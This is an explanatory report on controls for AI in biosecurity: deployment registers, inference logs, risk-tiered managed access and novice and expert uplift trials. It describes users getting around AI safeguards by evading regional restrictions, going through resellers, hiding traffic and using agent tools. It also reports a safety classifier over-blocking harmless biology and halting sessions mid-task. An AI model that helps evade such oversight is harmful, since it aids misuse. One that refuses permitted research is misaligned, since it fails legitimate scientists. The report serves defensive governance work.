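# Registers, inference logs and approved-use classes as controls on AI in biosecurity settings

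## Biological AI tools, the places that use them, and what a general approval covers

Model registers, inference logs and approved-use classes are controls on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in biological work. Laboratories, drug companies and public agencies use AI systems to search the scientific literature, analyse genetic data, plan experiments and design proteins. Most of this work serves medicine, agriculture or basic research, but some of these uses could also help someone trying to make a biological weapon. The controls are meant to allow legitimate work while making misuse harder to carry out and easier to detect.

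Research is dual-use when it has a legitimate purpose but someone could use its methods or results to cause harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a case in which researchers redirected a drug-discovery model, and within hours it had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules. Much of biology is dual-use in this broad sense, so oversight rules concentrate on a smaller group of projects. US policy uses the term "dual-use research of concern" for work that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health and safety. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) extends this definition to AI.

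How much AI adds to the danger is unsettled and depends on the task. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 novices in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve their ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of biological tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with a language model were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Models have improved since the laboratory trial, so current ones may help novices more than those it tested.

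The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024), defines biosafety as the principles, technologies and practices that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents or their accidental release. An infection caused by a faulty safety cabinet is a biosafety failure. WHO defines biosecurity as the protection and control of biological material, and of related technology and information, against unauthorised access, theft, misuse or deliberate release. A technician who copies restricted data for an outsider breaches biosecurity. In practice, biosafety and biosecurity measures overlap. The research organisation GovAI, in *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026), points out that restricting who may handle dangerous material also prevents accidents, and that reporting near misses can expose work outside the agreed protocols. WHO counts software and data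 among the materials that biosecurity has to protect, so a database can need safeguarding even at a site where nobody handles live viruses.

### General language models and biological AI tools

A general language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, learns from very large amounts of text and answers requests in ordinary language. It can summarise papers, write code for an analysis or suggest why an experiment failed. A biological AI tool is a model trained on biological data to predict, analyse or design biological molecules or systems. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, can estimate the effect of a mutation or generate new DNA sequences.

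Developers can train a general language model to refuse harmful requests by giving it examples and rewarding it for declining them. This works, though imperfectly, because a request in ordinary language often carries some sign of what the person wants and why. The input to a protein-design model might instead be a sequence, a structure or a set of constraints on the shape of the result, and a vaccine developer and a person with harmful intentions could submit identical inputs. Chan and colleagues conclude that the training methods behind refusal transfer poorly to biological models, because those methods presuppose a model that can represent intent and decline a request.

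Protection for most biological AI tools therefore has to come from outside the model. Developers can leave sensitive data out of the training set, limit who may use the tool, or screen its outputs. A hosted service may still use software around the model to block a request for a design related to a dangerous pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey that found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

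The two kinds of model increasingly work together. Pannu and colleagues describe efforts to add chat interfaces to protein and molecular design tools, which would let less experienced researchers use them. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's family of models for life-science research, is a current example of language models connected to specialist tools. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the launch in April 2026, along with a plugin that links models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

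Such links make it misleading to judge a model by itself. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that software that lets a model plan and use other tools can elicit help that the model alone would withhold. For control, the useful unit is the deployment, meaning a particular model version together with its tools, data connections, safeguards and permitted users. For example, a language model linked to a pathogen database is a different deployment from the same model without that link.

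### Hosted access and possession of the weights

A trained model consists of code and weights, the numbers it learned during training. Under hosted access, the weights stay on the computers of the company or platform that runs the model (the host). The user sends an input through a website or an application programming interface (API, a connection between two programs) and gets back an output. The host can check who the user is, record what they ask, screen inputs and outputs, and close the account. Several experts told Carter and Butchello (2026) that even a simple count of queries can flag unusual use. Their paper, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, is a proposal from the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

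When a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it has no practical way to recall them. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge, retrain it on new data, remove its built-in safeguards and pass copies to others. Chan and colleagues say that every safeguard they discuss becomes unenforceable once the weights are open. That is true for the developer and the general public, but an institution that installs the model on its own servers can still restrict and record what its staff do with it. The institution then has to do this work itself, because there is no outside host to do it.

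Developers also have options short of full release. Google DeepMind lets anyone run a version of AlphaFold 3 through a hosted service but gives the weights only to people who can show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and has openly released a smaller version for academic research. Carter and Butchello explain that withholding the weights is not always enough, because a technically competent user with the code, the training data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model.

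Their own framework is a form of managed access, in which only users who meet stated conditions may have the model. It sorts biological AI tools into four levels of risk and sets looser conditions for hosted access. At the highest level, a scientist who wants the full model must be identifiable and legitimate and have a specific project that requires it. Hosted use of the same tool requires a reason to use it instead of a specific project. At the lowest level, anyone may have either. Carter and Butchello also consider hosting fairer to many scientists, since a laboratory with little money may lack the computers and expertise to run a downloaded model.

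### Where the tools are used, and who controls them

In a university, researchers often get access to an AI product through the central computing office. WashU IT, at Washington University in St. Louis, announced that it would provide GPT-Rosalind in a dedicated workspace, with connections to public protein and genetics databases and guidance on responsible use. A university can decide who has an account and which internal data the product may access, but it cannot change the host's safeguards. It may also never learn that a research group has downloaded an open model onto its own machine. Many universities also have an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews laboratory work independently of the scientists proposing it. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft biosafety policy for research involving biohazards, which would strengthen the committees' role in the United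 States.

Containment laboratories, which may belong to a university, a company or a government, handle biological agents behind physical barriers and under strict procedures. They already control entry, staff training and the inventory of samples. Chan and colleagues make them responsible for the point where a digital design becomes a physical experiment, where a laboratory can require a person to authorise a safety-critical step, isolate automated equipment from other systems and keep logs that nobody can alter. The company hosting the model has no comparable control over laboratory work.

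Public-health and biodefence agencies use AI to detect outbreaks and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab for this purpose. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the wider initiative will bring the lab together with the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the lab trusted access to their models, along with up to £200 million in commitments. In the United States, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (2026) announces access for vetted developers and government partners. Agencies control their own staff and data, but they depend on the host for the model and much of the system around it.

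Drug companies are in a similar position with hosted models. OpenAI names Amgen and Moderna among its customers for GPT-Rosalind. Carter and Butchello observe that many companies already guard their data and in-house tools closely because they regard both as commercial property. These companies therefore have working access controls, but controls built to keep competitors out may not monitor what authorised employees are doing.

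AI hosts have the most direct control over a model. They decide which version a customer gets, what the safeguards block and how long to keep records. They know much less about the customer's laboratory, and OpenAI's conditions for GPT-Rosalind reflect this. An organisation must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own governance and misuse controls, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment. Much of the host's assurance therefore depends on the customer doing what it has agreed to do.

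### What a general approval checks

A general AI-use approval is an organisation's permission for its staff to use an AI product, given without regard to the particular project or task. Approvals vary between organisations, but they normally cover three matters. The first is data protection, which includes where the supplier stores prompts and files, how long it keeps them, and whether it may train models on them. The second is supplier security, which includes how the company guards against intrusion and handles accounts. The third is acceptable use. These rules might forbid staff to enter patient records or require them to check an answer before relying on it.

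Suppliers write their assurances with such reviews in mind. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an OpenAI help page for customers, cites SOC 2 Type 2, an independent audit of a supplier's controls, and standards aligned with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. It also states that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default. These assurances matter to a laboratory with unpublished results, but they depend on the contract, since the enterprise arrangements do not automatically apply to OpenAI's plan for academic laboratories.

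OpenAI handles permission to use GPT-Rosalind separately from subscriptions. One laboratory's approval does not cover everyone with an email address at the same university. Approval for Discovery, the tier for everyday scientific work, does not cover the Research tier, which has more capable models and needs a further review. OpenAI also has a related programme for vetted organisations that want to use its general models for biology. As with GPT-Rosalind, it asks applicants to describe their organisation and what they propose to do.

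### Five further controls

The controls examined here go beyond a general approval. A model register is a maintained list of the deployments an institution or authority knows of, with the risk level, owner and conditions of use for each. Approved-use classes are the categories of task for which staff may use a deployment, and prohibited-use classes are the categories forbidden to everyone. Retrieval restrictions limit the documents, databases and tools that an AI system may consult while it works. An inference log records the user, time, deployment, input and output for each use of a model. In a dual-use review, experts judge whether someone could misuse legitimate research to cause serious harm, and under what conditions the work may proceed.

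No published standard appears to require all five together. AI companies' access programmes include some of them, policy proposals recommend others, and dual-use review comes from older rules on research oversight. The combination is therefore a proposal, and evidence for one part does not necessarily support the others.

The example throughout is an invented containment laboratory that develops candidate vaccines against influenza. Its scientists use three systems. The first is a general AI assistant that they use to summarise papers and write analysis code. The parent institution has approved it for all staff. The second, which an outside company hosts, is a protein-design model that proposes more stable versions of a viral protein for use in a vaccine. The third is the laboratory's internal sequence database, which holds published and unpublished influenza sequences, along with notes on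 how particular variants behaved in experiments.

The laboratory decides who may open the database and whether to connect it to the assistant or the protein-design model. It does not hold the weights of either model, so it depends on their hosts to change the models or their built-in safeguards. The institution's general approval names only the assistant. The institution granted it after a review of data protection, supplier security and acceptable use, before anyone had suggested connecting the assistant to the database.

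## The case that a general approval is not enough

The argument against relying on a general approval has five premises, which concern the range of tasks one product can do, the tools and data connected to it, the projects its users work on, the supplier's safeguards, and the records of use. If these premises hold, an organisation that has approved a product still has to decide what its staff may do with it in hazardous biology, and it needs some way to check how they use it. The full argument does not appear in any single source. Its parts come from AI developers, biosecurity researchers and critics of the AI industry, and some are much better supported than others.

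### One product supports harmless and hazardous tasks

A scientist in the vaccine laboratory might ask the approved assistant to summarise trials of last year's influenza vaccine, and then ask how influenza viruses escape existing immunity. The second question is normal in vaccine research, but a detailed answer could also help someone who wanted a virus that vaccines do not stop. The institution approved the assistant without distinguishing between the two kinds of request.

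Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes that scientists making a live vaccine must grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five instances of working scientists using the company's Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. In one of these, a harder case than the medical examples, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had a model draft a grant application in about an hour on the genes that orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, use to disable immune defences. Knowledge of those genes is as useful for preserving or enhancing their function as for weakening the virus. The application was about weakening it, and Anthropic's safeguards let the request through.

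Institutions, however, approve other general-purpose tools, such as search engines and spreadsheets, once and don't review each use. Staff have the same professional and legal duties whichever tool they use. This is a good reason not to review every prompt, but a weaker reason to treat hazardous categories of work like any other, because an AI system, unlike a spreadsheet, may supply expertise that the user lacks. How much extra control this justifies depends on how much AI helps.

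### The deployment changes after approval

An approval can go out of date when a model's connected tools change, because those tools add to what the model can do. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) explains that AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps by themselves) may increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a project, from planning experiments to running automated laboratory equipment. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that agents can now do some biological design work on their own, which opens specialised tools to more people and lets experts test and refine far more designs than before.

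Some changes happen without any decision by the customer. During an eight-week trial in 2025, participants gained access to two newly released models (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Safeguards change too. Fable 5, an Anthropic model for general use, passes restricted biology requests to a less capable model. In August 2026 Anthropic revised the rules for this, and in its tests the number of biology requests passed on fell by about 85%. An institution that had approved Fable 5 before the revision was then using a noticeably different product.

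An IT department may already review new connections between systems, and its review would probably identify a plan to link the vaccine laboratory's assistant to its sequence database. But the reviewers would normally check whether data leave the institution and who can log in. The link could pass both checks and still let any authorised user ask, in ordinary language, which unpublished variants had behaved in worrying ways. The institution could address this by adding a biological question to its change procedure and repeating it whenever the model or its tools change, but it would then be relying on more than a general approval.

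### Vetting people does not vet projects

Checks on users give little information about whether a particular project is safe. They are still a sensible place to start, since a person who intends harm is dangerous with almost any tool. Developers' access programmes rely heavily on checks of people and organisations, and a laboratory may reasonably feel that it knows its own scientists.

In one of Anthropic's cases, a researcher with a credible institutional background exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Such research could help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also produce knowledge that someone might misuse, or lead to a laboratory accident. Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists in its five cases intended harm, but even a sincere scientist may not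 know what a project is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers on biological weapons, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

These researchers had reached Claude by evading Anthropic's regional restrictions, so they had not gone through a vetting programme. The cases show that a respectable scientist can be working on a hazardous project, but not how often vetting fails.

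DNA synthesis offers a precedent for checking both the person and the work. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), Edward You, who as an FBI agent helped develop the 2010 US guidance for DNA suppliers, explains that the guidance asks companies to screen customers as well as the sequences they order. He recalls that the group working on it had more expertise in identifying worrying sequences than in judging customers' intentions. Biosafety committees likewise approve individual projects, even when they know the scientists well.

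### The supplier sets its safeguards for the public

A supplier with millions of users has to choose safeguards that suit most of them. Anthropic relies partly on safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests or outputs in a restricted category. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. According to The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe*, users reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task. After the August update, Fable 5 still handed over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. An influenza vaccine laboratory would have constantly run into these limits.

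The same safeguards can miss work that a specialist institution would want to examine. In two of Anthropic's cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins and venoms, in projects they described largely as therapeutic. The classifier barely interfered, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from information about known weapons with catastrophic potential. The company concluded that in highly technical areas a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer its strongest biological capabilities.

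Unlike a laboratory, a supplier sees attempted misuse across many customers and can retrain its classifier when a new method of evasion appears. Few laboratories could build a better classifier. Trusted-access programmes can also give specialists looser safeguards. But if a supplier stops blocking virology for the vaccine laboratory, it will also block fewer of that laboratory's mistakes and abuses, and the laboratory will have to catch more of them itself. Local rules are therefore most useful as an addition to the supplier's safeguards, particularly where the supplier has relaxed them.

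### Nobody can check compliance without records

If the institution forbids staff to use the assistant for certain kinds of virus research but keeps no record of use, it cannot tell whether everyone has complied or whether it has missed a breach. Anthropic could investigate its five cases because it had some record of what the users had done. One platform serving virologists sent its traffic through a service that retained no data, to hide the content. Anthropic now regards some data retention as necessary for safe access to advanced biological capabilities.

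Records of prompts may expose unpublished results, and a collection of sensitive questions is a target for theft. The records can also be incomplete, because scientists who dislike being watched may turn to private accounts. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in the experiment they report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Their platform tracked every use of its models, partly to catch cheating by participants who were supposed to work without AI, but they could not rule out that someone had used a model elsewhere. These are strong objections to recording everything and letting many people read it, but an institution still needs some records in case it later has to investigate an incident.

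### Separating enforcement from model development

In *Biosecure-LLM Framework*, Palmer, Potter and colleagues make the more ambitious proposal that the bodies enforcing safety policy should be separate from the companies that build and sell the models. Safeguards cost money, slow a product down and may restrict abilities that customers pay for. A company that controls both the model and its safeguards therefore has a continuing incentive to relax the safeguards. Palmer and colleagues compare this arrangement to letting a drug company approve its own medicines.

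One proposed filter sits between the user and the model. It first checks the request and any retrieved documents for organisms, materials and techniques on official control lists. Mentioning a listed organism does not by itself trigger a block, because the rules are meant to separate scholarship from requests for working procedures. The filter then checks the model's answer and replaces restricted passages. When it intervenes, it records the rule that applied and the versions of the model and policy in use. Outside reviewers could verify, without reading the prompts, that nobody had altered these records.

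This design addresses two weaknesses in ordinary safeguards. An auditor usually cannot trace a general language model's refusal to a particular rule, and a supplier's safeguards are not connected to the institution's own roles and permissions. An external filter would also let an institution change models without rewriting its policy.

Palmer and colleagues suggest that a new regulator, a division of an existing agency or an independent certification body could control the filter. They argue plausibly that enforcement can be technically separate from the model, but they report no measurements of how well their filter works. The filter also checks only the traffic that passes through it, so a scientist could avoid it by running a downloaded model on another machine. An outside enforcer would also need up-to-date knowledge of attacks, much of which developers hold. A more modest option is for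 the laboratory's parent institution to run the filter and its biosafety committee to set the rules. This would remove the supplier's conflict of interest, although the institution would have its own interest in letting research proceed.

### The opposing case

A critic could accept most of these premises and still think a general approval is enough, because a design on a screen cannot cause an outbreak by itself. To make a modified virus, a scientist in the vaccine laboratory would need samples, equipment and entry to the containment area, and usually a committee's approval for the experiment. Existing controls already cover the step at which the danger becomes physical. On this view, AI is another source of scientific ideas, like a journal or a knowledgeable colleague, and institutions do not require scientists to get approval before consulting those.

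Some specialists also doubt that information is the main obstacle. CGSR (2026), the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, summarises an article on state weapons programmes which argues that, although AI can lower some barriers, the biggest practical difficulties remain real-world testing and delivery. *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (SFist, April 2026) quotes experts as saying that an attack would still take significant expertise. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic maintained that the outputs in question reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm.

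During an outbreak, waiting a week for permission to use a model could delay a vaccine or diagnostic test by a week. Reviews also take up the time of the few people qualified to conduct them, and frustrated scientists may move to tools that nobody oversees. The early restrictions on Fable 5 show that broad controls can obstruct legitimate biology, though there appear to be no published measurements of how much AI approvals slow vaccine or diagnostic work. The objection about delay is strongest against case-by-case approval of routine tasks. An institution could reduce delays by limiting review to a small group of hazardous tasks and agreeing emergency uses in advance.

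Physical containment does not stop someone from taking a design or an unpublished dataset out of a laboratory on a laptop and using it elsewhere. Palmer and colleagues note that cybersecurity traditionally protects networks and devices, while biosecurity concentrates on containment and materials, and that AI systems fall between the two. A committee may also review a proposed experiment only after an AI system has done much of the design.

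In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenge the belief that the need for hands-on skill will stop amateurs from making biological weapons. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and they warn that safety assessments that rely on such barriers may create a false sense of security. The case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire practical skill alone. However, chemistry is different from virology, and one success does not show how many others failed.

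### Trials with novices

Researchers call the additional help that AI gives "uplift", and usually measure it by comparing people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. The largest laboratory test is a trial by Hong and colleagues, in which 153 novices worked alone, over 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 novices access to leading language models, with safety classifiers switched off, and limited the other 76 to the internet.

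Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a benefit, and Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled results across tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Participants in both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

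Specialists had expected a larger effect. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that respondents thought a fivefold uplift in a repeat trial would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a collective judgement, but it suggests what would change specialists' minds.

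Results on computer-based work are very different. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biological problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. AI made them 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those using it outscored experts on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result does not mean that the novices had become as capable as the experts. On many tests the models did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices were not using them as well as they could.

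The two studies are compatible, since answering a question about a procedure is easier than carrying it out. Both mainly tested models from 2025. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies whose results suggest that the models' age matters. Two studies from 2024, one with 30 experts, found no significant uplift, while a later trial reported a 2.53-fold uplift with Claude Opus 4. The studies used different tasks and scoring, so these results do not show a clear trend.

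A newer trial, reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), compared two AI models. Novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either Beam or Kimi K3, another developer's model. The Beam group scored lower, but the sample was small and the difference was not statistically significant. The trial also addressed a narrower question than the other trials did, which was whether releasing Beam would add to the help already available from Kimi K3.

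### Experts and developers' assessments

Novices may be the wrong people to test. *LLMs Didn't Help Novices Build Viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that uplift to experts matters more than uplift to novices and will come first, because experts already have the practical skills that novices lack. This argument is especially relevant to a containment laboratory, where the users are trained scientists with access to equipment. No published trial appears to have measured AI uplift for experts doing physical laboratory work.

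In its 2026 trials of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested 33 biologists with doctorates on planning. Those who could use a model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. No plan was fully workable.

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold. It placed the model below the higher one but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups.

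In August Anthropic made a similar statement about Fable 5, the version for general use. It said its assessments showed that the model "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, meaning capabilities the person could not find elsewhere. This claim goes well beyond what the companies had said in April about chatbots repeating public information. It is still a developer's judgement about what its model could do, and the announcement gives no trial results. Anthropic used the claim to explain why it was blocking so much biology, and Fable 5's safeguards are meant to keep that uplift from the public.

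Anthropic published more detail in its September assessment of Mythos 5.1. Biology experts tried to develop dangerous scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet given a model the top rating, for help comparable to that of a world-leading specialist. In a separate exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a language-model specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise had no comparison group working without AI, so it cannot show how much the model contributed.

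Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 remained below the higher threshold, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would catch. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with the conclusion but criticises its basis. The human testing may have involved fewer than ten experts, and Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its biological and chemical findings. Other experts are more worried. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years.

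Most of this evidence concerns the premise that one product supports both harmless and hazardous tasks. AI already helps substantially with digital biology, and the developers' assessments suggest that this help now extends to experts. Its effect on physical work is much less certain. The premise about tools and data has less evidence behind it, because neither of the large novice trials tested a model connected to specialised biological software. Hong and colleagues warn against applying their results to such systems.

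In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to dual-use work, despite the suppliers' safeguards on the models. Developers have since introduced stronger safeguards, so that figure may not describe current products. Uplift studies cannot settle whether vetting a person is enough or whether an institution needs records, because the answers depend on how organisations work. Vetting could be insufficient and records could be needed even if AI gave very little help, but there would then be much less reason to pay for the extra controls.

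## Model registers

The other four controls depend on an institution's register of its AI deployments, because a laboratory cannot restrict or log the use of a system it does not know it has. The vaccine laboratory's register would have separate entries for the assistant and the protein-design model.

Several other records resemble a model register and can help someone compile one, but none of them shows what a particular laboratory does with a model. Most IT departments keep a software inventory, a list of products and licences that helps them install security updates and control costs. It would show that the institution pays for the assistant, but not that a virology group had connected it to pathogen data. A model card is a developer's description of a model's training, testing and intended use, and every customer gets the same one. A public risk index compares tools from around the world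 without regard to who is using them. A government registry of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, gives regulators a record of what developers have built.

Some systems don't need a full entry. The Frontier Model Forum focuses on tools that contribute materially to biological design, engineering or experimental planning, and excludes many that only classify, interpret or check data. A laboratory could make the same distinction in its register, giving a protein-design model a full entry and a program that finds errors in sequencing data a single line.

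### Why an entry describes a deployment

Chan and colleagues argue that a capability's risk tier depends on what the system can do, who can access it and how serious the consequences of misuse could be, so the same capability can belong in different tiers in different settings. A register entry that described "the protein-design model" in general would miss these differences, and the gap would become clear when one of those factors changed.

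A register entry should give the model's version as well as the product name, because the host can replace the model without changing the product name or login page. An entry that lists only the product would then still look correct, even though its risk level came from an assessment of a model the laboratory no longer uses. If the entry includes the version, someone can compare it with what the host is running now, but only if the host discloses version numbers. The laboratory should therefore ask for notice of changes in its contract and, if possible, for the right to stay on the old version until it has reviewed the new one. The notice should also cover safeguards, because a host can change what its filters block without changing the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

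A fine-tuned copy of a model, which is one that someone has trained further on extra data, needs its own entry in the register because the assessment of the original gives little information about the copy. Carter and Butchello point out that some APIs let users fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. If the vaccine laboratory did this with its unpublished influenza data, the copy might become much better than the original at predicting how new variants behave. A software inventory would probably count the two as one product.

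A new database connection is the easiest change to overlook because the model and its version stay the same. If the laboratory linked the protein-design model to its internal sequence database, only a record of data connections would show the change.

The disadvantage of registering deployments is the number of entries. A laboratory with three systems might use them in a dozen combinations, and few biosafety officers have time to assess a dozen deployments from scratch. The laboratory could reasonably register only the combinations that staff use, and decide in advance which changes, such as a redesigned menu, are too small to need a fresh assessment. Adding a new source of pathogen data would still need one.

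### What an entry contains

No published standard appears to specify what a laboratory's register of AI deployments should record. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, is a useful precedent. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) explains that organisations in the programme must name a responsible contact and disclose which agents they handle, who has access to them and what security measures are in place. Inspectors confirm the information. Many containment laboratories already keep such records for their samples, so a similar record for AI systems would be familiar.

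The table gives a possible entry for the protein-design model. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry for the protein-design model | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of the protein engineering group, with the biosafety officer as deputy | Who must act on a change, and whom to call after an incident |
| Version | Version 2.1 with the host's standard safeguards; the host gives 30 days' notice of changes | Whether the last risk assessment still applies |
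| Form of access | Hosted, through an API; no copy of the weights; fine-tuning switched off | Which controls the host provides and which the laboratory must add |
| Risk level | 3 (medium), set by the biosafety committee | How strict the conditions should be |
| Permitted users and classes | Six named scientists; stabilising influenza proteins for candidate vaccines | Whether to grant a new account or allow a new kind of task |
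| Data connections | Published protein structures; no link to the internal sequence database | Whether a proposed connection needs review |
| Log location | The laboratory's security server; the host keeps its own records for 90 days | Where an investigator should look, and how quickly |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if another field changes | When permission lapses unless the committee renews it |

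Some of these fields record what the deployment lacks. The committee records that there is no link to the sequence database, so adding one would clearly be a change, and a scientist who wanted the link could not reasonably assume that the existing permission covered it. The entry also names an individual as owner because a committee that meets once a month may miss an email from the host about a new version.

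The permitted classes come from a separate list of task categories that the register only refers to, so the laboratory can revise its rules for a category without rewriting every entry.

### Assigning a risk level

Carter and Butchello proposed the most detailed published framework for this in January 2026. They based it on six case-study interviews with developers and funders of biological tools and data, interviews with 15 experts, and a workshop. They wrote it for developers and platforms deciding who may have access to a tool, so a laboratory that uses its levels internally is adapting it.

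An assessor starts with misuse-relevant capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone design or produce a more harmful pathogen or toxin. Carter and Butchello list misuse scenarios for eight types of tool, and the assessor judges how far the tool could help to bring one about. Three further factors can justify a higher level:

- The developer trained or tested the tool with new experimental data. Good data on pathogens are scarce, so such a tool may be able to do things that others cannot.
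- The tool can produce novel designs that work, especially if experiments have confirmed this.
- The tool works across a wide range of organisms.

These factors together determine one of four levels, but there is no formula for combining them. The conditions for access depend on both the level and the form of access.

| Risk level | Example given by Carter and Butchello | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
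|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of many kinds of protein or genetic sequence, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of one gene-therapy virus to evade existing immunity, and is unlikely to work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
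| 4, high | A model trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on how variants function | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access the tool |

At each level above the lowest, API users face the conditions that would apply to users of the full model one level down, because the host can still monitor API use. A developer that hands over the full model has to rely on the licence instead. Carter and Butchello suggest an ordinary open-source licence at level 1. At level 2, users could pass the model on only to other identifiable, legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 they could not pass it on at all.

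The checks on users become stricter with each condition for access. To check that a user is identifiable and legitimate, a host might confirm an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution. If users must also have a reason for access, the host would confirm their identity by video call or official document, and look for publications or other signs that they belong to the scientific community. If access requires a specific project, the host would also check the plans, for example through grant documents or a colleague who knows the work. DNA suppliers often go further when a customer orders a high-risk sequence, and ask for signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer.

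Level 3 is a reasonable choice for the vaccine laboratory. Its protein-design model works on a viral protein, and making such proteins more stable is useful in a vaccine but also appears among the misuse scenarios. However, the model handles only a narrow group of viruses, so it is closer to the gene-therapy example than to the level 4 example. Because access is hosted, checking each scientist's identity and affiliation would satisfy the framework. The laboratory can easily ask for more, since it already knows its staff and their projects.

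If the laboratory fine-tuned the model on its internal database, the resulting copy would combine influenza sequences with experimental results on particular variants. This is close to the level 4 example. Each scientist would then need a reason to use even the hosted copy, and anyone who wanted to hold its weights would need a specific project.

At level 2, the framework lets any identifiable, legitimate user download a broad biological model, provided that nobody has validated it experimentally. The user can then fine-tune it on better data and produce a tool that belongs at a higher level. The developer's rating describes the model at release, so an institution has to rate its own copy again after fine-tuning.

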